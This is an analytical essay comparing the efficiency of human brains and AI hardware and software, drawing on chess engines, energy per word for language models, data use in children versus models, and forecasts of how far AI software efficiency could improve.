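Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, avoids some of this uncertainty by counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one operation, whatever its effect. With an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators (chips built to run neural networks) in a survey he used performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed that figure. He projected that within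 about ten years, a digital multiplication might need no more energy than a synaptic operation.

On paper, the newest chips have already caught up with the brain in operations per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's R200, which enters volume production in 2026, at a peak of about 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second on roughly 2,000 watts, or about 25 trillion operations per joule.

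| System | Operations per joule | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, from Olin-Ammentorp | 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ | One operation per spike at a synapse |
| Brain, from Sharma | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, divided by 20 watts |
| El Capitan, a 2024 supercomputer | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 64-bit arithmetic, sustained on a benchmark |
| Nvidia R200, running a model | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 4-bit arithmetic, maker's peak |
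| Nvidia R200, training a model | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 4-bit arithmetic, maker's peak |
| AI chips in real use in 2026 | About 10¹² | Sharma's working assumption |

The R200's peak overstates its efficiency relative to synapses, because chip makers count a multiply-and-add as two operations. The chip performs the equivalent of a synaptic operation at most 12.5 trillion times per joule. Makers' "sparse" peaks also count multiplications by zero that a chip skips. Sharma assumes that chips in real use manage about a trillion operations per joule once moving data, cooling and idle time are included. On that assumption, the brain would be 3.5 to 35 times as efficient as chips by Olin-Ammentorp's count, and 50 to 5,000 times by Sharma's.

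A synaptic operation may also amount to more or less than one FLOP. Dendrites can combine signals in ways that one multiplication doesn't capture, and the synapse may change its strength at the same time. Carlsmith mentions detailed neural-network models of single neurons that would put the whole brain at about 10²¹ FLOPs a second. But neurons are noisy and many seem to do nearly the same job, so a program might get the same result without imitating each one. He finds the arguments that his main range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

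Sharma infers that a 20-watt cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition. Operation counts can't show that, because a chip may need fewer operations than a brain to recognise the same pattern. Suppose that matching human vision takes 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate. A chip that performs a trillion FLOPs per joule would then need 1 watt. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so it would use 0.2 to 2 watts if power were proportional to the number of neurons. On these rough figures, the chip and the visual cortex use about the same power.

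### Why chips rarely reach their peak

A chip's peak figure describes its arithmetic, but chips running language models often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chip has to read the model's weights for each one. A model with 10 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 10 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, can hold less than 100 megabytes close to its arithmetic units, according to Olin-Ammentorp, so it has to fetch the weights from main memory again for every token.

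The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, enough to go through the weights 330 times. At two operations per weight, it performs 6.6 × 10¹² operations a second. This is about 0.3 percent of its peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵, so most of its arithmetic units are idle.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means answering many users at once so that each weight the chip fetches serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token with a batch of *b* requests as

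*E*(*b*) ≈ (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*,

where *k* is the energy for loading the weights and *m* is the energy each request needs for itself. Large batches make *k*/*b* small, but every user waits longer for the next word. Newer chips depend on batching at least as much. By Sharma's figures the R200 reads 22 terabytes a second, so to reach its peak it has to use each 4-bit weight about 570 times for every time it loads it.

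A brain avoids this penalty because its connection strengths stay in place. It also has far more of them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest memory among the 170 accelerators was 288 gigabytes. Storing the synapses in Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to work out the brain's anatomy again at every time step (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

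### Chess on less than two watts

Comparing brains and machines on completed tasks avoids having to decide what counts as an operation. Chess suits this comparison because its rating system puts people and programs on the same scale.

For Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025), a chess enthusiast called EvilNalu tried to find a computer slow enough to give the world's best players an even match. The slowest one he owned that could run Stockfish 17.1, a leading chess program, was a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a bare circuit board with the kind of processor found in a cheap phone fifteen years ago. On it, Stockfish examined only 2,200 positions a second, compared with millions on a good desktop computer. It still decisively beat a program similar to the one that drew a match in 2002 with Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion.

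To make the games closer, he slowed the processor to 1,600 positions a second and gave it less time. Its opponent, standing in for a top human, was Stockfish 1.0 on a fast desktop, which he rated at about 2,850. With a thirtieth of its opponent's time, the slowed processor scored 36 points out of 100, for a rating of about 2,750. With a fifteenth of the time, it scored 59.5 points, for a rating of about 2,900, above Carlsen's highest rating.

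EvilNalu didn't measure power, but RasPi.TV put the Zero W at about 0.6 watts when idle and found that its wireless chip adds 20 milliamps to what the plain Zero draws. O'Reilly's *Reviewing power supply requirements* gives a maximum of 350 milliamps for the plain Zero under stress. Adding the wireless chip's 20 milliamps brings this to about 1.85 watts at 5 volts. Raspberry Pi, the maker, lists a minimum of 0.6 to 1.2 watts for the newer Zero 2 W.

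The board draws 1.85 watts but uses only a fifteenth of the normal thinking time, so it averages about 0.12 watts over a full-length game. A grandmaster's brain uses 20 watts throughout, or about 160 times as much. Even counting only the extra watt or so that mental effort adds to the brain's consumption, the board uses about an eighth as much.

The board uses 160 times less energy than the brain, even though its hardware performs far fewer operations per joule. At its reduced speed it performs at most 6 × 10⁸ instructions a second, or about 3 × 10⁸ per joule, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the brain's lower figure of 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per joule. Its software must therefore use about 1.7 million times fewer operations than the brain. An instruction can do more than a synaptic operation, since it may add two 32-bit numbers, and most of the brain's operations have nothing to do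 with chess. But even if only 5 percent of the brain's operations were for chess, the ratio would still be about 85,000.

The rating is the weak point, because EvilNalu's games were all between programs, and two versions of the same program tend to show a larger rating gap against each other than against other opponents. The threshold of 100 positions a second could therefore be too low, but the board at full speed examines 22 times that many, which leaves plenty of room for error.

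Games against people support the result. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that a handheld chess program scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina, beating a grandmaster rated 2,522. Its performance rating was 2,938. According to *Mercosur Cup 2009*, published by HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine, it ran on an HTC phone with a 528-megahertz processor. A phone like that draws a few watts at most. Ten games give only a rough rating, since drawing one of the games it won would have lowered the rating by about 130 points, and the program did not play the world's top players.

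Hasegawa (2018), in *Energy efficiency in motion and thought*, wrote that a brain playing Go or chess uses five to six orders of magnitude less energy than the supercomputer it plays against. For a 20-watt brain, that implies a machine drawing 2 to 20 megawatts. The energy use of one large machine is weak evidence of how much energy chess requires, because a programmer can always use more power than a task needs. The figure was also nearly a decade out of date for chess by 2018.

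All these figures leave out the energy used for learning. A grandmaster needs years of practice, and Stockfish's developers run thousands of test games to check each change to the program. The figures also leave out the energy used to see the board and move the pieces, which an operator did for Pocket Fritz in Buenos Aires.

### New software on old computers

A chess program on a modern phone benefits from both better chips and better software, but only the software matters for the argument about brains. A 2020 forum post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, separated the two by limiting a modern program to the number of positions that older computers could examine. It found that Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat him. The post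 estimated that better software had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the same experimenter, repeated the work a year later with measured speeds of old computers and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Home-computer programs of the period didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the software gain was still worth about ten years of hardware progress. The dates are loose, because the post's results show Stockfish 8 passing a rating of 2,850 at somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 positions a move. A 386 computer from 1989, which examines about 1,000 positions a second, would already exceed that range with about 180,000 positions in three minutes, the usual time per move in championship games.

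Stockfish has continued to improve since then. In EvilNalu's test, Stockfish 17.1 reached a rating of about 2,900 by examining about 20,000 positions a move, while Stockfish 8 needed about 100,000. The saving in computing time is less than fivefold, because Stockfish 17.1 spends longer on each position. On EvilNalu's machines, it examined only about 35 percent as many positions a second as Stockfish 6.

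Another post in the series, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software accounts for about 60 percent of the combined gain. The post's estimate is 50 to 70 percent, based on how much of the rating gap the faster processor closed. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the balance might differ in slower games.

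The two processors, an Intel i7-4770K and an AMD 5950X, have power ratings of 84 and 105 watts, so the newer one examined roughly six times as many positions per joule. In eight years, better software saved about five times as much energy as better hardware did. Programmers mostly learned which moves aren't worth examining and how to judge a position more accurately, neither of which required a new physical principle.

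### Why chess may be a special case

The chess results show that the brain is far from the efficiency frontier for chess, by a factor of at least 160 in energy and probably more. They don't show that it is far from the frontier for thinking in general, and neither does people's slowness at mental multiplication.

Chess suits computers better than most problems do. The rules fit on a page, so a program can work out the exact result of any move with very little computation. A position fits into a few dozen bytes. Each game also has a clear result, so developers can test thousands of small changes to a program and keep those that help. By contrast, someone deciding whether to change jobs has no exact model of what will follow, and may not find out for years whether the decision was good. Brains also faced no evolutionary pressure to become good at searching through exact sequences of moves,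 which takes fast, error-free memory that neurons don't have.

Some tasks also need a minimum amount of computation that no software can avoid. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives the example of trying to run a self-driving car on an Atari. Even chess programs play much worse once their computation is cut far enough. Halving Stockfish 8's computation from 17.5 million positions a move lowers its rating by only 14 points, but cutting it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowers it by 335. Human vision and conversation might already be near the point where a further cut would sharply reduce performance, and the chess results don't show whether they are.

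Chess shouldn't be dismissed entirely, because the savings don't depend wholly on hand-written chess knowledge. Leela Chess Zero, which learned to judge positions with a neural network instead of using rules its programmers wrote, reached a rating of about 3,000 on an old Pentium computer and needed only about twice the computation of Stockfish 8. But Leela still searches through exact sequences of moves, as Stockfish does.

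### The energy in a written answer

Language models are a better test, since they handle many of the same tasks as people. Olin-Ammentorp compared them with human speech. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. For twelve language models running on Nvidia chips, he doubled published measurements of energy per token, assuming two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain. English text needs closer to 1.3 tokens per word, so his conversion overstates the models' energy use.

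Sharma's efficiency figure for 2026, a trillion operations per joule, also suggests that a language model uses less energy per word than the brain. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which takes 0.2 joules. That is 0.4 joules per word by Olin-Ammentorp's conversion, or a fifteenth of the energy the brain uses per word of speech.

This advantage depends heavily on batching. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If it served one user at 330 tokens a second with the 10-billion-weight model described above, it would use up to 2 joules per token, or 4 per word, which is not much less than a person uses. A model ten times larger would use about 40 joules per word.

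Companies have also published energy figures for whole answers. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) reported 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant. That includes idle machines and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would give less than 60 percent of that figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in 2025, without saying how the company measured it. A brain takes 43 seconds to use the energy Google reported and 61 seconds to use the amount Altman gave.

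People write much more slowly than they talk. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an author writes 300 words an hour. At that speed, a brain uses 240 joules per word, or 60,000 joules for a 250-word page, about 70 times the energy of Google's median prompt.

| Task | Energy | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
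| Speaking a word | 6 joules | Thinking beforehand, the rest of the body |
| Writing a word at 300 an hour | 240 joules | The rest of the body, research, education |
| Generating a word with a large model in 2026, from Sharma's figure | 0.4 joules | Training, hidden reasoning |
| Answering the median Gemini prompt in 2025 | 860 joules | Training, the user's device, the length of the answer |

The ratio of 70 doesn't measure software efficiency, because Google doesn't say how long or how good the median answer was, and many prompts ask for something a person could answer in one sentence. Someone also has to read and check the answer. Five minutes of checking uses 6,000 joules of brain energy, seven times what the model used to produce the answer.

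Models that reason at length before they answer use far more energy. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimated that the most energy-hungry models of early 2025 needed around 30 watt-hours for a long prompt, which is about what a brain uses in 90 minutes. The estimate was based on response times and likely hardware, because the companies hadn't published measurements. Whether a machine or a person uses less energy therefore depends on the model and the question, and for hard questions the two can be close.

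Energy comparisons between brains and machines usually leave out training on both sides. According to Olin-Ammentorp, training a model with 10 billion weights takes as much energy as 25 years of human life. At 100 watts for the whole body, that is about 22 megawatt-hours. The largest training runs use thousands of megawatt-hours, and each thousand equals the energy about 46 people use in 25 years. But one run serves every copy of the model. If the copies gave 100 billion answers, a training run of 5,000 megawatt-hours would add only 0.05 watt-hours to each answer.

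### Words heard and words read

Machines look much worse if we count how many examples they need. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games of Go against itself before it surpassed the best humans. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Professionals also study other people's games, but far too few to make up the difference.

The gap is wider for language. Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, recorded 329 American families and found that young children were within earshot of about 12,300 adult words a day. At that rate, the total is 4.5 million words a year and nearly 60 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is more than 450,000 times the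 13-year-old's total.

The comparison is a little unfair because the model learns law, medicine, programming and over a hundred languages, and no 13-year-old knows a thousandth of that. A fairer comparison would measure how much language a model can learn from as many words as a child hears.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that, on the competition's tests, the winning design beat some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly cover grammar and short comprehension questions. A model can do well on them and still be unable to hold a sensible conversation, which a 13-year-old does easily.

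Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the words that people spoke nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. The video covered only about 1 percent of the child's waking life, but recognising a few dozen common objects is a small part of what a two-year-old can do with words.

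Researchers can reduce the data a model needs by using more computation. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that entries trained with more computation generally scored higher, although all had the same limit on training words. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the data to 200 million tokens but did not limit computation. They trained several models, combined their predictions and made other changes, which together matched a standard method that had about five times as much data.

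The brain may be making the same exchange. At 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations a second, the low end of Olin-Ammentorp's count, a child's brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations for every word the child hears. Training a model with 100 billion weights takes about 8 × 10¹¹ per word, some 600 times fewer. Most of the child's operations serve other purposes, but a child also goes on using words after hearing them, in play, in talk and perhaps in sleep. If that explains how children learn from so few words, the brain has found a different balance between data and computation and not necessarily better software. (Some forecasters think brains are still undertrained for their size, a claim that matters for estimates of future machine efficiency.)

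Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as 36 trillion tokens of text. But that much sensory input can't be essential to learning language, because children blind from birth also learn to talk, and touch, hearing and conversation supply far less raw data than sight. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, followed several of these children and found that their language developed much like that of sighted children, though some started slowly.

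### How much comes from inheritance

Children must inherit something that helps them learn language, since chimpanzees raised in human homes heard the same speech and never learned its grammar, even when their trainers used signs. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape brains for learning about the world, which one could call a kind of training that AI developers have to repeat from scratch.

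But genes can't contain much learned knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, at least 80,000 times as many. Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch a "genomic bottleneck" and argued that genes must encode general rules for wiring the brain. Such rules can still greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs by making some ideas easier to learn than others.

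In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) first trained a network on many small artificial languages, so that it started with useful expectations about how languages work. It could then learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, which ordinary networks can't do. But when they trained it on several million words of English, it did only slightly better than a network without the earlier training. Either children inherit much richer expectations than this network had, or expectations about grammar are not the main reason they need so little data.

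For premise 5, whether a machine could have the brain's advantage matters more than whether that advantage is inherited. Wiring rules and learning rules count as software under the chip test, so engineers could in principle use them without growing neurons. The whole genome would fit in 750 megabytes, and the part that shapes learning must be smaller. That part is still not easy to find, because nobody yet knows how to read a learning rule from a genome, and evolution produced this one through trials on an enormous number of animals.

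## Estimates of how efficient machine software could become

Forecasters usually start from the human brain when they estimate how much better AI software could get. They work out how much computation a person uses while growing up and learning a profession, then guess how much less a better learner would need. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, puts software about 12 orders of magnitude from its limit. A longer paper from the same group, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), puts the gap at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Both estimates include differences between people as one of seven factors.

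Both estimates are measured in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the FLOPs, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips.

These estimates also concern the efficiency of training, not the energy a system uses to think afterwards. If a better method makes a language model 100 times smaller without loss of ability, each answer takes 100 times less computation, but training takes about 10,000 times less because the smaller model also needs about 100 times less data. This kind of improvement therefore reduces computation by only half as many orders of magnitude in use as in training, though other improvements can help both equally.

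### Counting up from a human lifetime

Davidson and Houlden assume that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs.

They measure the remaining room for improvement from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research, meaning that a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training such a system takes 10²⁸ FLOPs and that, once trained, it gets as much from each operation as a human expert does. People would then learn 10,000 times more efficiently than the system. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen this gap from 4 orders of magnitude to a range of 2 to 6. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, would produce the same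 spread by itself.

Forethought started from GPT-6 instead and gave it 10²⁹ FLOPs, which makes the gap 5 orders of magnitude. The 10²⁹ figure assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and nobody had yet released a GPT-6 to check it against. The note then adds Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 orders for the distance between human learning and the limit, which gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The two estimates agree largely because both use this range, which is their most speculative part.

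That part is the product of seven guesses.

| Factor | Reason people learn less efficiently than they might | Possible gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A life is too short to train so many synapses | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Irrelevant data | Experts spend at most 8 hours a day on their subject | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data quality | Most lessons are far from the best possible | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
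| Physical constraints | Signals are slow, and synapses learn only from their neighbours | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Human variation | Nobody has all the best gene variants | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Learning rules | Evolution searches blindly | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People can share thoughts only through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplying the factors means adding their orders of magnitude, which gives a total of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extremely high and suspected that some factors overlap, so they cut it to 10. For example, human variation probably overlaps with the brain's learning rules, which have their own row in the table, because any gene variants that help people learn faster may do so by improving those rules.

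A total of 14 orders of magnitude also requires every factor to be at its maximum at once. If the factors were independent and each was uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale across its range, the total would average 9 orders of magnitude and have a 90% chance of falling between about 7 and 11. Adjusting for overlap lowers the middle of the range from 9 to 7.

Leaving out human variation lowers the seven-factor total from 4–14 to 3.5–13 orders of magnitude. Subtracting the same four orders from the upper end gives 3.5 to 9, and the whole distance from the first automated AI research becomes 5.5 to 15 instead of 6 to 16. Rejecting the argument from human differences completely would therefore remove less than a tenth of the estimated orders of magnitude.

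Davidson and Houlden estimate that a system trained with a fixed amount of computation could become as capable as if it had used up to 10¹⁰ times more. They expect that the computation needed to match a person could be cut by a much smaller factor. Cutting 10²⁴ FLOPs by ten orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁴, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second. Nobody could learn a profession in that time with any software. Even a cut of four orders would leave only about 28 hours of brain activity.

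These figures far exceed any past gain. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the computation needed to match GPT-2. They call how far software is from the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty".

The limit matters because they use it to forecast how quickly AI would improve once it did its own research. In their model, *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress speeds up as long as *r* is above 1. In the median case, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress stops speeding up after about 1.8. Removing human variation from the estimate of the limit lowers that to about 1.7. Across all their simulations, they find a roughly 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more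 than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

### A hundred IQ points for ten times the computation

For the human variation factor, Davidson and Houlden imagine combining all the best mutations found in different people and making more changes of the same kind. They think this might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. To convert points into computation, they use a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 points. A hundred points is then 3.3 doublings, and

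2^(100/30) ≈ 10.

The bottom of their range, a factor of 3, corresponds to about 48 points.

Brain size offers a rough check on the 30 points, since a larger brain presumably performs more operations in a lifetime. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so a brain one standard deviation larger, or about 10 percent, goes with 3.6 more IQ points. Doubling a brain takes slightly more than seven increases of 10 percent, which would add about 26 points. This is close to 30, but it depends on treating the whole correlation as causal and extending it far beyond the normal range of brain sizes. The lowest and highest correlations in the same analysis give 11 and 40 points.

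More learning time doesn't seem to have the same effect. A 30-year-old has lived twice as long as a 15-year-old, so if doubling the computation were always worth 30 points, the average 15-year-old would score about 70 on a scale where the average 30-year-old scores 100. In fact, 15-year-olds do much better than that on reasoning tests. Perhaps older brains learn less readily, or reasoning tests don't measure most of what people learn after 15.

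The human variation factor is larger if extra computation adds fewer IQ points, because a better design worth 100 points then replaces more computation.

| IQ points per doubling of computation | Basis | Computation that 100 points would replace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Brain volume, highest correlation | 6 times |
| 30 | Davidson and Houlden | 10 times |
| 26 | Brain volume, main correlation | 14 times |
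| 11 | Brain volume, lowest correlation | About 600 times |

So the factor could plausibly be nearly three orders of magnitude instead of one. Human variation would then matter more, but the total still wouldn't depend mainly on it.

The conversion becomes less meaningful the further it goes. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above average, and on a bell curve only about one person in 76 billion would score that high. IQ scores measure only rank, so nobody knows what a person with an IQ of 200 could do, or whether the step from 160 to 200 would be as useful as the step from 100 to 140. The IQ scale is a bigger obstacle than the genetics, since breeders have moved the weight of chickens by about 30 standard deviations. But a machine would benefit only if the genes that raise IQ work by changing wiring or learning rules, which engineers could imitate, and not by making better cells.

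### Is the brain undertrained?

The estimate for the largest factor, too little data, comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022 implies that developers get the most from a fixed amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens for each of the model's weights.

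Davidson and Houlden apply the Chinchilla rule to people by treating each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a weight and assuming that the brain takes in one data point a second. A person would then take in about 10⁹ data points in thirty years, but the rule would call for 2 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 63 million years.

DeepMind's formula for the error *L* of a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training data is

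*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

The first term is error that no model can avoid, the second comes from having too few weights, and the third from having too little data. With the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. A much smaller network trained on more data would do equally well. The one that needs the least computation has about 250 million weights and trains on about 8 billion tokens, which takes roughly 47,000 times less computation than a network with the brain's numbers. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher who did the calculation for Davidson and Houlden, got a reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32,000 times.

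This result is a good reason to doubt that the formula applies to brains. A network with 250 million weights is a sixth the size of the full GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, whose text tended to become incoherent within a few paragraphs. If brains followed the formula, people would be no better than such a network at whatever they learn. People evidently learn far more from a billion data points than a language model would, so we can't use a law fitted to language models to estimate how much a brain would gain from more data.

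The result also depends on what counts as a data point. One per second is a reasonable guess for words or events, but the eyes deliver far more. The formula gives very different savings at other rates.

| Data points a second | Data points in 30 years | Saving from a smaller network with more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁹ | 47,000 times |
| 1,000 | 10¹² | 200 times |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 8 times |

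Davidson and Houlden accept that brains might follow a quite different law. Another reason they give for thinking that brains are undertrained is that animals don't live long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. This is a sensible argument, because lifespan depends on disease, accidents and ageing, and there is no reason evolution would have matched it to the number of synapses. The argument supports some gain but can't be used to estimate its size.

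Without this factor and human variation, the other five give 2.5 to 8 orders of magnitude before any reduction for overlap. Some of these have a clear basis. A machine can study 24 hours a day, three times as long as the most diligent expert. The brain also has physical constraints. It can't use one set of connection strengths in several places at once, as language models do, and a synapse can't adjust itself according to an error at the far end of the network. But Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how much removing these constraints would help, and that the first machines to match people will have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory. They also point out that the brain's hardware and software evolved together, while AI developers improving software on existing chips can't design both together.

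### The spread between AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses differences between researchers instead of IQ. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste, their term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

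They use the second number as a unit for measuring machines. They define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as a system that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. Two steps of 3.25 multiply to about 10, so they estimate that such a system would advance AI software ten times as fast as one that matched the best human. The two systems would work at 250 and 25 times the pace of people without AI.

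Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that research taste could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best human, or about six successive 3.25-fold steps. They assume this because they see no sharp fall in returns near the top of the human range and know of no reason to think people are near the limits of intelligence. The survey doesn't support the 1,000-fold figure, because it covers only the size of one step, as estimated by eight people, and not how many more steps are possible.

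Researchers' salaries are also cited as evidence of large differences in ability. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts pay at about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a superstar, but it calls vastly superior ability the "naive explanation". If a company spends $10 billion on computing, someone who makes that spending just 1 percent more productive adds $100 million in value, which could justify a very large salary.

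The group's later forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), still includes the ratio between the best and median researchers, which it combines with how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, better taste alone isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before, whereas in the April forecast each took about 30 percent less time. The forecasters attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. Their uncertainty is still large, and doublings get faster in 38 percent of their simulations.

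METR, which measures what AI systems can do, doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It warns that progress after automation could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

Extrapolating research taste has the same problem as extrapolating IQ. In an online discussion of the AI Futures model, a reader asked whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would really find research ideas 50 times better. The model had apparently multiplied quality by 3.7 for every three standard deviations, and 3.7³ is about 50. The reply cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggested that each standard deviation adds about as much near the top of the human range as lower down. The survey gives the rule some support within the human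 range, but no person is nine standard deviations above the median.

Davidson and Houlden use ranks to describe what a gain in effective compute would mean. They borrow a guess from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million times more effective compute would improve a system's rank within a profession by 8 orders of magnitude. If the median technical employee at a leading AI company is the thousandth best in the world, the best is 3 orders of magnitude ahead in rank. The machine would then be 8/3, or about 2.7, times as far above the best human as the best human is above that employee.

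This assumes that each tenfold improvement in rank reflects the same improvement in ability, which isn't true if ability follows a bell curve. In that case, the best person in a profession of a million is about 1.7 standard deviations above the thousandth best. Another 8 orders of magnitude in rank would add only 2.9 standard deviations, or 1.7 times that gap, rather than the 2.7 times the assumption implies. The 2.7 figure would be right if ability followed a power law.

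Combining Greenblatt's guess with the survey answer of 6.25 gives a way to test the Forethought model. Three orders of rank multiply research speed by 6.25, and each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 8/6 orders of rank, so it should multiply research speed by

6.25^(8/18) ≈ 2.3.

Davidson did much the same calculation in an online discussion and got 2.2, while his model's settings implied about 4. He acknowledged that this was a fairly big discrepancy, and it compounds over six orders of magnitude, since 4⁶ is about 4,100 and 2.3⁶ is about 150. For his guess, Greenblatt also assumed that some of the extra compute would go into more copies and faster thinking, which explains part of the difference.

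### What is left in the chips

Better chips would add to any gain from software. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000 in operations per joule. Its central estimate is a factor of about 200, which would give 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The peak figure for Nvidia's R200 is 2.5 × 10¹³, about 190 times below the central estimate.

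Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

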